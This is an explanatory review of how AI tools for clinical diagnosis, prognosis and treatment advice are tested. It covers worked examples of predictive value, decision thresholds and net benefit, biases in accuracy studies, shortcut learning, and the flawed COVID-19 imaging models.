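# The safety of AI tools for diagnosis, prognosis and treatment advice: what the evidence shows and why they are hard to evaluate

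## What the tools do and how they are tested

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient while the clinician is deciding on care. Hospitals have used simple versions for decades, mostly reminders and warnings that follow rules written by people, such as an alert when two drugs interact. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) tools instead give a program large numbers of past examples, and the program adjusts itself until its outputs fit them. These tools can handle scans, heart tracings and free text, for which people could not write adequate rules. But nobody can check a tool by reading the rules it has learned, so confidence in it has to come from testing.

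### Four kinds of tool

An image reader picks out signs of disease in a scan or photograph. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one from Toronto for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that sometimes clears up by itself and sometimes needs surgery. The tool uses two ultrasound images of a kidney to estimate the probability that it has an obstruction requiring surgery, and produces a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the result. The child's doctor can use this probability to help decide whether to operate early or order further tests, some of which involve catheters and radioactive tracers.

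A risk score forecasts what will happen to a patient. ArteraAI Prostate uses digitised pathology slides to estimate long-term outcomes for men whose prostate cancer has not spread, which doctors can consider when choosing treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in August 2025, according to Imaging Technology News' *AI-Digital Pathology Software for Prostate Cancer Care* (2025). An alert system repeatedly makes this kind of forecast and warns staff when the risk passes a set level. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals adopted, does this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

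Treatment recommenders propose an action. UpDoc, a prescription product for adults who take insulin, collects information about blood glucose, meals, symptoms and missed doses through a conversation with the patient. A separate component then issues insulin-dosing instructions under rules that a physician has set, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy to drug and device companies, which draws on the FDA's decision summary. The patient acts on these instructions at home.

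The fourth kind uses a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and answers free-form questions. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, which comments on clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. Each time the officer finishes a field in the electronic record (complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends everything written so far and a summary of local guidelines to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer may open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on. The officer always makes the final decision.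 In one case, a red warning led an officer to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

### How many there are

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices is the best-documented measure of the field's scale. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) reports 1,430 authorisations up to 31 December 2025, 1,094 of them (77%) in radiology. The FDA's update of 4 September 2026 brought the total to 1,614. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that 1,230 of these (76%) were in radiology and 154 were cardiovascular devices, the second-largest group.

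Published totals differ mainly because they have different cut-off dates. The September 2026 update covers decisions only up to 29 June, and the FDA also adds older devices retroactively, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The early December 2025 update stopped at the end of September. Radiology Business' *Dozens of new AI-powered devices make FDA's list of approvals* puts that update's total at just over 1,300 devices, 1,039 of them for radiology.

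Authorisations have risen steeply by any count. Lee and Youn found an average of two a year up to 2015 and 331 in 2025. Radiology's share peaked at 85.5% in 2020–2022 and fell to 77.5% in 2023–2025. Radiology probably leads in large part because hospitals digitised their scans, in a common format, long before most other records.

These figures are a poor guide to how much AI clinicians use. Lee and Youn warn that authorisation does not mean adoption. They also count each authorisation separately, so an updated version of an old product is counted again. At least 465 of the radiology entries are general software for processing or managing images rather than diagnostic tools. The FDA also cautions that its list is not comprehensive, since staff find devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. Some software is missing because it falls outside the legal definition of a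 device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), this exemption can cover software that makes recommendations to a health professional, provided the professional can independently review the basis for them. Depending on its design, a commenting tool like AI Consult might therefore be used in American clinics without appearing in any of these counts.

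The FDA seems to have authorised a device that uses a language model, although sources disagree. Its database shows that UpDoc received clearance on 23 December 2025, as Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) reports. The company did not announce until 25 June 2026 that patients interact with language models in its product. It calls this a first, a description that McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) attributes only to the company. The Congressional Research Service could find no generative AI device in June 2026, and Mesko wrote in September that there was none, but these statements look out of date.

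### Measures of accuracy

Researchers score a tool against a reference standard, the test or expert judgement they treat as the truth. For the Toronto kidney reader, it was whether the child eventually had surgery for the obstruction. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it leaves unflagged. Clinicians looking at an alarm want to know the positive predictive value, which is how likely a flagged patient is to be ill. It depends heavily on prevalence, the share of patients tested who have the condition.

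Take 10,000 patients and a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

| | 1% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 2,000 |
| Patients without it | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| True alarms | 90 | 1,800 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 200 |
| False alarms | 990 | 800 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 of 1,080 (about 8%) | 1,800 of 2,600 (about 69%) |

The software is the same in both columns. Most of its alarms are right in a specialist clinic, where one patient in five is ill, but eleven of every twelve are false in a screening programme, where few people are ill. Raising the tool's sensitivity to 99% would lift the predictive value in screening only from 8% to 9%, because it would not reduce the false alarms among the 9,900 healthy people. Raising specificity to 99% instead would cut those false alarms to 99 and lift the predictive value to about 48%.

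Most tools produce a score, and someone has to choose the decision threshold above which the clinician acts. A lower threshold catches more ill people but raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold, which makes it useful for comparing tools. It is the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen ill person above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. But a clinic has to use one particular threshold, and the right one depends on how the harm of missing an ill person compares with the harm of acting needlessly. A measure called net benefit quantifies this trade-off.

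The AUROC also reflects only the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a risk of 20% should have the event. If a fault halved every score, the AUROC would stay the same, but those 100 patients would now be given a risk of 10%. A doctor who treats anyone above 15% would leave them all untreated.

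### From old records to live patients

Developers usually start with a retrospective accuracy study, running the tool on stored cases with known answers. The Toronto team had images of 1,643 kidneys from 294 patients and kept back a random fifth for testing. On that fifth, its tool had an AUROC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. This result shows that the images contain enough information to tell the two groups apart, but not how well the tool would work elsewhere, because the test cases came from the same scanners and clinic as the training cases.

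External validation deals with part of that problem by testing the finished tool on patients from places or periods not used to build it. Kwong and colleagues recount that the Epic Sepsis Model was already in wide use when an outside evaluation found that it ranked patients poorly and was poorly calibrated. But external validation still typically relies on stored records assembled afterwards. *TRIAGE*, a review of how researchers assess medical AI, lists what such records leave out, including time pressure, interruptions and missing information, and warns that offline results can substantially overstate reliability in practice.

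The next step is to run the tool silently on live patients as they arrive, without showing clinicians the output. Kwong and colleagues did this from August to December 2020 with 523 kidneys, and the AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50. The tool classified every kidney as obstructed, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero. Judged by sensitivity alone, it would have seemed to improve. The team first suspected dataset shift in the patients, meaning that the new children differed from those the tool was built on. The new children were younger and more often had the obstruction on the right, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and re-saving the new ones as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85.

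After retraining, the tool reached an AUROC of 0.91 on 711 further kidneys, which most people would call excellent, with 97% sensitivity and 54% specificity. Only 75 of those kidneys were obstructed, so at these rates the tool would have flagged about 73 of them correctly and about 293 others wrongly. About one flagged kidney in five was obstructed.

Silent running, in which a tool's outputs are hidden from clinicians, is safe because it doesn't affect patients' care. An NHS evaluation of an AI tool that reads chest X-rays, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, hid the outputs from radiologists for that reason. But hiding the outputs also prevents researchers from learning whether they would help or mislead clinicians. Practice also varies a good deal. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review of how hospitals test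 and oversee these tools, found that silent running still has no standard method.

To find out how clinicians use the advice, researchers compare their decisions with and without it, on stored cases or in a working clinic. Stored cases make the comparison easier to control, but nobody's health depends on the answer, and the participants know they are in a study. A comparison in a working clinic is more realistic, but unless researchers assign the tool at random, the clinicians who have it may differ in other ways from those who don't.

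A randomised trial removes that difficulty by randomly assigning patients, clinicians or whole clinics to care with or without the tool. The groups are then alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the tool. The result applies to the version of the software tested and the kind of clinic that took part. Trials rarely detect uncommon harms; one with 5,000 patients would probably miss an injury that affects one in 10,000.

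Monitoring after release can detect such injuries because it covers far more people. It can also show whether a tool stays accurate as scanners, patients and the software itself change. But it lacks a comparison group. If deaths fall in the year a hospital installs an alert, monitoring alone cannot separate the alert's effect from that of new staff or a milder winter.

Few products go through the whole sequence of tests. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found a randomised trial for LumineticsCore, which detects diabetic eye disease from eye images. For two other AI tools that read eye images, the published evidence stopped at silent testing (SELENA+) and retrospective studies (OphtAI). Of the 1,357 AI devices cleared in the US by 5 December 2025, only three had been evaluated against outcomes such as death or readmission, according to *1,357 AI medical devices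 cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026).

### Process measures and patient outcomes

Even a randomised trial may not show whether a tool helps or harms patients, depending on what it measures. A process measure records what clinicians did or found, such as scans ordered, polyps detected or notes improved. A patient outcome is something the patient experiences, such as death, illness, disability or readmission.

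A tool can improve process measures, such as error rates, without a clear improvement in patient outcomes, as happened in the Nairobi clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors where clinicians had the tool. When staff telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. A later randomised trial with more than 9,600 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics also found better notes and recommendations but no significant change in short-term patient outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

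One explanation is that the errors the tool prevents seldom do lasting harm, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician writes down. Another is that prompts to document more fully improve the notes, and therefore the ratings, more than the care. Or the benefit may be real but too small to detect. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers should start from the patient outcome they want and work backwards, but acknowledges that randomised trials are expensive. If AI Consult really did cut the share of patients not feeling better from 4.3% to 3.8%, a trial would need about 24,000 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if it randomised clinicians rather than patients. Detecting a change in the notes takes far fewer patients, which partly explains why process measures are so much more common.

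## What a wrong answer costs in medicine and in consumer products

Streaming services routinely try out new recommendation software on their customers, and hardly anyone objects. Medical tools need slower and more expensive tests because their mistakes can do more harm. *Rise of the Machines*, a review of AI in medicine and medical laboratories, notes that a faulty algorithm may suggest the wrong film on Netflix, but in diagnosis or treatment it can endanger a patient. A tool's error rate is therefore only part of its risk, as five radiology societies argue in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. They advise hospitals to also ask which errors to expect and how likely someone is to detect them.

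| | Poor film recommendation | Missed cancer | False sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| How severe is it? | A dull evening | Harsher treatment or early death | Needless blood tests and antibiotics, and staff time taken from other patients |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, by choosing another film | Often not, if the cancer has spread | Usually, though drug side effects can last |
| Does anyone notice? | The viewer does, within minutes | Perhaps nobody, until symptoms appear | Sometimes, when test results come back |
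| Did the person choose the risk? | Yes, and can cancel the subscription | Rarely, since the hospital chose the software | Rarely, and the patient may be too ill to be asked |
| How many people can one fault reach? | Millions | Patients at every hospital that uses the software | Patients at every hospital that uses the software |

Film recommendation is among the least harmful kinds of consumer software, so the table shows a larger contrast with medicine than most other consumer products would. The row on noticing errors is probably the most important, because people can't correct an error they haven't noticed. A person whose scan was wrongly reported as clear has no reason to come back. A false sepsis alarm can also go unnoticed, because if the patient gets antibiotics and recovers, the staff may well credit the alarm for the recovery.

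Clinicians worry that AI errors are especially hard to spot. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, an interview study, 17 of 22 participants raised the problem of wrong answers that look certain. One surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistake usually shows, for instance through "the uncertainty in their voice". Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, found some support for this worry. They gave seven AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic X-rays, that experts had picked because they expected pattern matching to fail on them. Physicians graded 177 of the 224 answers as failures, and those answers were fluent and expressed no doubt. The failure rate is little guide to performance on ordinary cases, but the missing doubt is a problem wherever a clinician relies on tone to decide what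 to check.

Illness and a lack of clinical knowledge also make patients vulnerable, as *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* points out. Even people who choose to describe their symptoms to a chatbot often can't judge the reply.

### One fault, many patients

Reach matters in medicine because it multiplies errors that are severe and hard to notice. Reach alone doesn't set medicine apart, since film recommenders reach more people than any medical tool.

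British general practices used a formula called QRISK2 to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. The formula was sound, but TPP, which makes a widely used patient record system, had omitted or mismatched some of the diagnosis codes that fed into it. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), the errors affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients at about 2,600 practices, in some cases as far back as 2009. TPP found the fault only in April 2016.

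Most of the scores were only slightly wrong, and the UK regulator judged the overall risk to patients low (MHRA, 2016). The danger was to people whose score had fallen on the wrong side of a treatment threshold. Some had gone without cholesterol-lowering statins that their correct score would have justified. Others were taking statins, but their corrected score was below the threshold. Geddes conceded in *QRISK2 review process*, NHS England's letter to general practices, that nobody could say what this second group's risk would be without treatment, because the statins had already lowered the cholesterol reading used in the score.

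A doctor's mistakes affect only his or her own patients. Doctors' mistakes also partly differ, because they learn from different teachers and patients and their attention lapses at different moments. Copies of one model contain the same learned numbers and give essentially the same output for the same image. If a type of tumour was rare in the training data, every hospital that bought the model is liable to miss it.

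Suppose two readers each miss one cancer in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same cancer only once in a hundred. If both are copies of the same software, they miss the same cancers, so a second reading adds nothing and one in ten is still missed, even though each reader is as accurate as in the first case.

Getting the second opinion from another company's system helps less than one might hope, because different systems often fail on the same cases. All seven systems that Sharma and colleagues tested failed the same 11 cases, and on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases most of them picked the same wrong option. Pairs of systems had matching pass-or-fail results 74% of the time, compared with an expected 67% if their failures had been independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more often when both are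 wrong. Outside medicine, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Doctors' mistakes overlap too. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared two models and two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions with biopsy results. Both pairs failed together more often than chance would predict, and the dermatologists' results overlapped even more than the models'. This is partly because some images are hard to read. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) found that dermatologists did worse on the images that several algorithms had misread, partly because of poor image quality. Difficulty doesn't explain all of the overlap, though. In the study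 by Toups and colleagues, the two models shared failures most often on the darkest skin, 8.2 percentage points above the rate expected from independent errors, whereas the dermatologists' overlap didn't vary significantly with skin tone. A comparison with only two dermatologists is weak evidence about doctors in general, but it suggests that the case against relying on one model is much stronger for copies of the same product than for rival products.

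"Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that this can make decisions worse overall even if the algorithm is the most accurate choice for each user alone. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics have overstated the danger. Their main example is hiring, where the number of jobs is fixed, so a shared algorithm changes who is left without work but not how many people are. This argument doesn't apply to diagnosis, because diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't stop another from being diagnosed correctly. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm can lose the benefit of pooling independent judgements, and this objection applies directly to second opinions.

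They also say that sharing has an advantage, because faults in a single algorithm may be easier to find and remove. QRISK2 partly supports this. The fault had lasted up to seven years by the time TPP found it, but TPP could then correct every practice's calculator and list the patients to review. Nobody could do that for the separate misjudgements of thousands of doctors.

### Missed illness and false alarms

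A false negative harms a patient mainly by reassuring the patient and leading the doctor to look elsewhere or wait while the disease advances. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a Swiss hospital that did not involve AI. Staff had paused the blood thinner of a patient with a history of clots. Three days later the patient developed sharp chest pain, and then fever, low blood pressure and a growing need for oxygen. The doctors suspected pneumonia, but a chest X-ray showed no sign of it and they decided to observe. Later that day the patient fainted, and a CT scan found clots in both lungs. The X-ray may have been accurate about pneumonia, but the doctors were wrong to treat it as reassurance about the patient's overall condition. An AI tool that checks images for only a few conditions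 can lead doctors to make the same mistake.

A false positive leads to further tests and sometimes to treatment. Another patient in the same study had a fever and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The doctors diagnosed a skin infection and gave antibiotics. They also found a very high level of D-dimer, a blood marker that rises with both clots and infection. An ultrasound found no clot in the leg, and an allergy ruled out the usual lung scan, so they started a blood thinner as a precaution. When the patient deteriorated overnight, they blamed a clot in the lungs. By morning the patient needed emergency surgery for necrotising fasciitis, an infection that rapidly destroys tissue. The D-dimer result, apparently a false alarm, had led the doctors to give a risky drug and, worse, had distracted them from the real illness.

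False alarms also affect later patients. Staff who check eleven false alarms for every true one, as in the screening example, have good reason to take the next alarm less seriously, even though it may be correct.

Overdiagnosis is a different problem, in which a test correctly finds a disease that would never have harmed the person. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of prostate cancer. Doctors generally advise a biopsy for men with a raised level of PSA, a protein in the blood, but only a small proportion of these men have the high-grade cancer that benefits from early treatment. Finding a low-grade cancer counts as overdiagnosis, and the biopsy itself is painful and can cause sepsis. If an accuracy study uses "any cancer on biopsy" as its reference standard, each of these findings is scored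 as a success, so a more sensitive tool could score higher while doing more harm.

### Setting the threshold

The decision threshold should follow from how bad the two errors are. Suppose that acting on an ill person does an amount of good *B*, and acting on a healthy person does an amount of harm *H*. For a patient whose risk is *p*, acting is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*. At the threshold *t* the two sides are equal, which gives:

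*t* / (1 − *t*) = *H* / *B*

If missing an ill person is nine times as bad as acting needlessly, *H*/*B* is 1/9 and the threshold is 10%. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%.

The threshold thus depends on the treatment as well as the disease. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. Its benefit equals its harm for patients with a 10% risk of a heart attack. If the drug were twice as effective, that threshold would fall to 5%, even with the same software predicting the risk.

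People also weigh the errors differently. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. Clinicians from several countries suggested risk thresholds for extensive surgery from 5% to 40%. Choosing 5% means accepting 19 needless extensive operations for each cancer treated, while choosing 40% means accepting only three for every two cancers treated. Patients differ too. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) contrasts those who dread a missed disease with those who above all want to avoid unnecessary surgery. A developer who sets one threshold for everyone makes this choice for them.

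Net benefit uses the same ratio to put both errors on one scale. In the form that *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives, with TP for true positives, FP for false positives and N for all patients, it is:

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The screening example had 90 true alarms and 990 false ones among 10,000 patients:

- At a 5% threshold, net benefit is 0.009 − 0.099 × 0.0526, or about +0.0038.
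- At a 10% threshold, net benefit is 0.009 − 0.099 × 0.1111, or −0.0020.

Taking no action for anyone scores zero. At a 5% threshold, the tool is as useful as one that finds 38 ill people per 10,000 with no false alarms. At 10%, it is worse than having no tool. The two calculations differ only in the assumed harm of acting on an alarm, which might be low if the alarm leads to a blood test and high if it leads to an operation. The tool breaks even at a threshold of about 8.3%, which is also its positive predictive value.

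The loss at 10% arises because this tool gives only a yes or a no. If it gave well-calibrated probabilities, staff could avoid the loss by flagging fewer people at the higher threshold. Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every evaluation report a measure such as net benefit, alongside the AUROC and calibration, because good statistical performance alone can't show that a tool is worth using. But net benefit only estimates what would happen if staff acted on every alarm and the treatment worked as assumed.

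### Mistakes without the tool

Keeping AI out of clinics until the evidence is complete can also harm patients, because unaided clinicians make mistakes that a useful tool could catch. This harm is hard to see, since a cancer that an unused tool would have caught looks like any other late diagnosis.

Marx and colleagues estimated how common such mistakes were among patients admitted to the general medical wards of five Swiss hospitals in 2022. Two experienced internists independently read patients' records in chronological order, using a standard questionnaire to look for missed opportunities to make a correct and timely diagnosis. Senior colleagues helped settle disagreements. The reviewers found at least one error in 52 of 347 patients, or 15%, with an uncertainty range of about 12% to 19%. The errors harmed 43 of the 52, five of them severely.

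Deciding what counts as an error is difficult, though. The two internists independently agreed on an error in only 18 patients, and they identified most of the other errors by discussing cases on which they had differed. Reviewers who know how an illness turned out may also judge the earlier decisions too harshly. An American study with similar methods found an error rate of 7%.

National totals are even less certain. Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, estimated that 795,000 Americans a year die or are permanently disabled because of a missed or delayed diagnosis, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. They multiplied the number of cases of 15 dangerous diseases by error and harm rates from earlier clinical studies, then scaled the result up to all diseases. More conservative assumptions gave 549,000. None of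 these figures includes overdiagnosis or harm from unnecessary tests, so the total harm from diagnostic mistakes is presumably higher.

Even the lower estimates describe a great deal of harm, and AI shouldn't have to be perfect when doctors aren't. But a high rate of human error shows only that there is room for improvement. In the Swiss study, doctors had failed to consider the right diagnosis, or had considered it late, in 40 of the 52 patients, and software that suggests diagnoses might help with that. In 30, they had failed to follow up promptly on an important finding from the physical examination, which software can't help with if it never receives the finding. Whether waiting harms patients also depends on the tool. Rejecting the one in the screening example would deprive patients of a benefit if the right threshold is 5%, but spare them a net harm if it is 10%.

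## How accuracy studies overstate performance

Whether a tool does more good than harm depends heavily on its sensitivity and specificity, and published figures for both are often too high. Most come from retrospective studies, in which researchers choose the stored cases, the labels and the threshold, and any of these choices can distort the result. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the distortion can make a tool look worse as well as better. Errors that make a tool look better probably go uncorrected more often, because researchers look for a fault when results are disappointing but not when they are good.

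### The patients and their labels

The quickest way to set up an accuracy study is to compare patients who have a definite diagnosis with healthy people. This leaves out the patients doctors most need help with, such as those with early disease or another illness that looks similar. Suppose a tool detects 95% of advanced lung cancers and 50% of early ones. If four-fifths of the cancers in the study are advanced, its measured sensitivity is 86%. In a clinic where three in ten are advanced, it is about 64%. Using healthy people for comparison also inflates specificity, because healthy lungs are less likely than lungs scarred by old infections to be mistaken for cancerous ones.

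Results also mislead when only some patients get the reference standard, such as a biopsy. Biopsies are invasive, so doctors mostly do them when a scan looks suspicious. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and a tool flags 70 of them along with 90 healthy people. All 160 flagged patients have a biopsy, but only one in ten of the other 840 does, so biopsies reveal 3 of the 30 cancers the tool missed. A study that counts only patients who had a biopsy would report that the tool found 70 of 73 cancers (96%), when it found 70 of 100.

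| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy for everyone | 70% | 90% |
| Analysis of biopsied patients only | 96% | 47% |
| Patients without a biopsy counted as healthy | 96% | 90% |

The last row is the most misleading because 27 missed cancers are counted as correct all-clears, and nothing in the results reveals the error. In a retrospective study, a radiologist will have decided who had a biopsy based on their own suspicion rather than the tool's output. The effect is similar if the radiologist and the tool tend to miss the same cancers.

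Large studies need labels for thousands of patients, and researchers often take them from radiologists' reports or billing codes. These record what a doctor concluded or what a hospital charged for, which isn't always what the patient had. Random errors in the labels make a good tool look worse than it is, because some of its correct answers are counted as wrong. But a tool that makes the same errors as the labels looks better than it is. For example, if a radiologist overlooks a tumour, the scan is labelled healthy, and software that learned from such reports and also overlooks the tumour is scored as correct.

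### Leakage, small samples and late thresholds

Data leakage occurs when information from a tool's development accidentally gets into its evaluation. In imaging, this easily happens when patients have several scans each and researchers divide the data by scan rather than by patient. The software may then match the ribs or pacemaker in a test scan to the same patient's training scans and give the diagnosis attached to them. This makes the measured accuracy higher than it would be for new patients.

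A related fault is using information that staff wouldn't yet have when they needed the forecast. A sepsis score that takes antibiotic orders as an input may only be detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. It will perform well when tested on complete records but be of little use to staff treating patients.

A small study can easily overestimate or underestimate a tool's accuracy. If a tool finds 27 of 30 cancers, its sensitivity is 90% in that study, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. Selective reporting then biases published results upward. If ten teams each test a tool with a true sensitivity of 80% on 30 ill patients, the luckiest team can expect a result of about 90%, and that result is the most likely to be published. The same bias arises when one laboratory tries ten versions of its software and reports the best.

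Choosing the decision threshold after seeing the test results also overstates accuracy. The threshold that best separates those patients does so partly by chance, and it will do less well on the next group. Researchers can avoid this by setting the threshold on the development data.

Comparisons with clinicians can be unfair in a different way, by lowering the clinicians' score without changing the tool's. A radiologist at work knows the patient's age, symptoms and history and can look up earlier scans. If researchers provide only the image, they test the radiologist on a task that few radiologists ever do. Sometimes the tool and the clinicians aren't given the same test. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 82 studies that compared image-reading software with health professionals, only 14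 of which tested both on the same set of outside patients.

### Shortcut learning

A model learns whatever separates the groups in its training data, even if it has nothing to do with the disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The best-known example is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). Its images included X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, where about 34% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. A neural network could identify which of these two places an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Scanner settings, image processing and the metal letters that technicians place beside the patient all vary between hospitals. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.86 for pneumonia.

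A model can also use the way an X-ray was taken as a clue to the diagnosis. Patients who are too ill to stand usually have the image taken from the front instead of the back. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) warn in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* that a model may therefore learn to associate the view with severe disease. They also describe an experiment by Maguolo and colleagues, who removed the lungs from chest X-rays. Software could still identify which public collection an image came from, with an AUROC between 0.92 and almost 1. It could also identify COVID-19 cases with an AUROC of 0.68, which some people might have taken for a modest but real diagnostic ability if the lungs had been visible.

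These networks were trained for one task on fairly small collections. A larger model isn't obviously safer, since it can also score well by using a shortcut that predicts the label. General-purpose models that accept both text and images are also harder to check. Kachmar and colleagues note that researchers may have no access to the training data or the model, and that the company may change the service at any time. Outsiders therefore often can't rule out that the test images were in the training data.

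### The COVID-19 imaging models

In 2020, hundreds of teams built models to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays and CT scans, or to predict how patients would fare, and nearly all the faults above appeared in their work. Roberts and colleagues searched for papers released by 3 October that year. Their preprint identified 319 relevant papers, set most aside because the methods were too poorly described to reproduce, and examined the remaining 61 in detail. The 2021 journal version covered 62 models, and none was of potential clinical use, according to the University of Cambridge, which led the work. The reported accuracies of the better X-ray models had ranged from 88% to 99%.

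The choice of patients was the most common weakness. Sixteen of the 61 papers used the same collection of pneumonia X-rays for comparison, usually without mentioning that it came from children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could do well by distinguishing adults from children. Images copied from publications probably overrepresented severe and unusual cases.

The labels on the COVID-19 images were often doubtful. Anyone could upload images to many of the public collections, and nobody could confirm that the patients had COVID-19. Doctors had commonly diagnosed the other pneumonias from the images alone, and many of the models also had only the images to work from. Many teams compared their model with the PCR swab test, even though PCR results had often supplied the labels. A model can't score higher than its own reference standard, so these comparisons couldn't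 have shown an improvement over PCR.

Leakage came mainly from what Roberts and colleagues call Frankenstein datasets, which were assembled from other collections and released under new names. One team reported an external validation on a dataset that contained both of the collections it had used for training. Another 47 papers had no external validation. Of the 32 diagnostic models with clear image counts, only six had a test set of more than 1,000 images. Only one of the papers that gave a sensitivity and specificity from a single test set stated the threshold used.

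Of the 61 papers, 54 had a high risk of bias in at least one area, and the other seven had an unclear risk in at least one. Some of the models may still have been useful. Roberts and colleagues had also excluded 258 papers, some from leading journals, for poor documentation alone, and a few of those may have described sound software. But nobody could tell which models worked, so hospitals had little reason to use any of them.

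The problem extended beyond imaging and began before the pandemic, though the rush of the pandemic must explain some of it. In *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) began a running review of models built on all kinds of patient data. Every model for predicting death in its July 2020 update had a high risk of bias in at least one area, according to *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*. Moons and colleagues cite two decades of reviews that found most published prediction models to be of poor quality.

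### Checklists for authors and reviewers

Researchers have responded with two kinds of checklist. Reporting guidelines list what authors should disclose, while appraisal tools help readers judge whether a study's design could have distorted its result. Both are necessary because a study's design can be good or bad regardless of how well authors report it.

| Name | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
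| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting prediction studies | Published April 2024 |
| STARD-AI | Reporting AI diagnostic accuracy studies | Published September 2025 |
| PROBAST+AI | Appraising prediction studies | Published March 2025, replacing a 2019 version |
| QUADAS-3 | Appraising diagnostic accuracy studies of any kind | Published February 2026 |
| QUADAS-AI | Appraising AI diagnostic accuracy studies | Announced 2021; no final version found by 30 September 2026 |

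PROBAST+AI has 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they tested it. Several cover the faults above. Reviewers check whether the patients were representative, whether the people who assigned the labels were unaware of the model's inputs, and whether each input would have been available at the time of use. They also check that the sample was large enough and that no data leaked. One question concerns test sets that researchers have artificially balanced. If half the patients in the screening example had been ill, the tool's positive predictive value would have been 90% instead of 8%.

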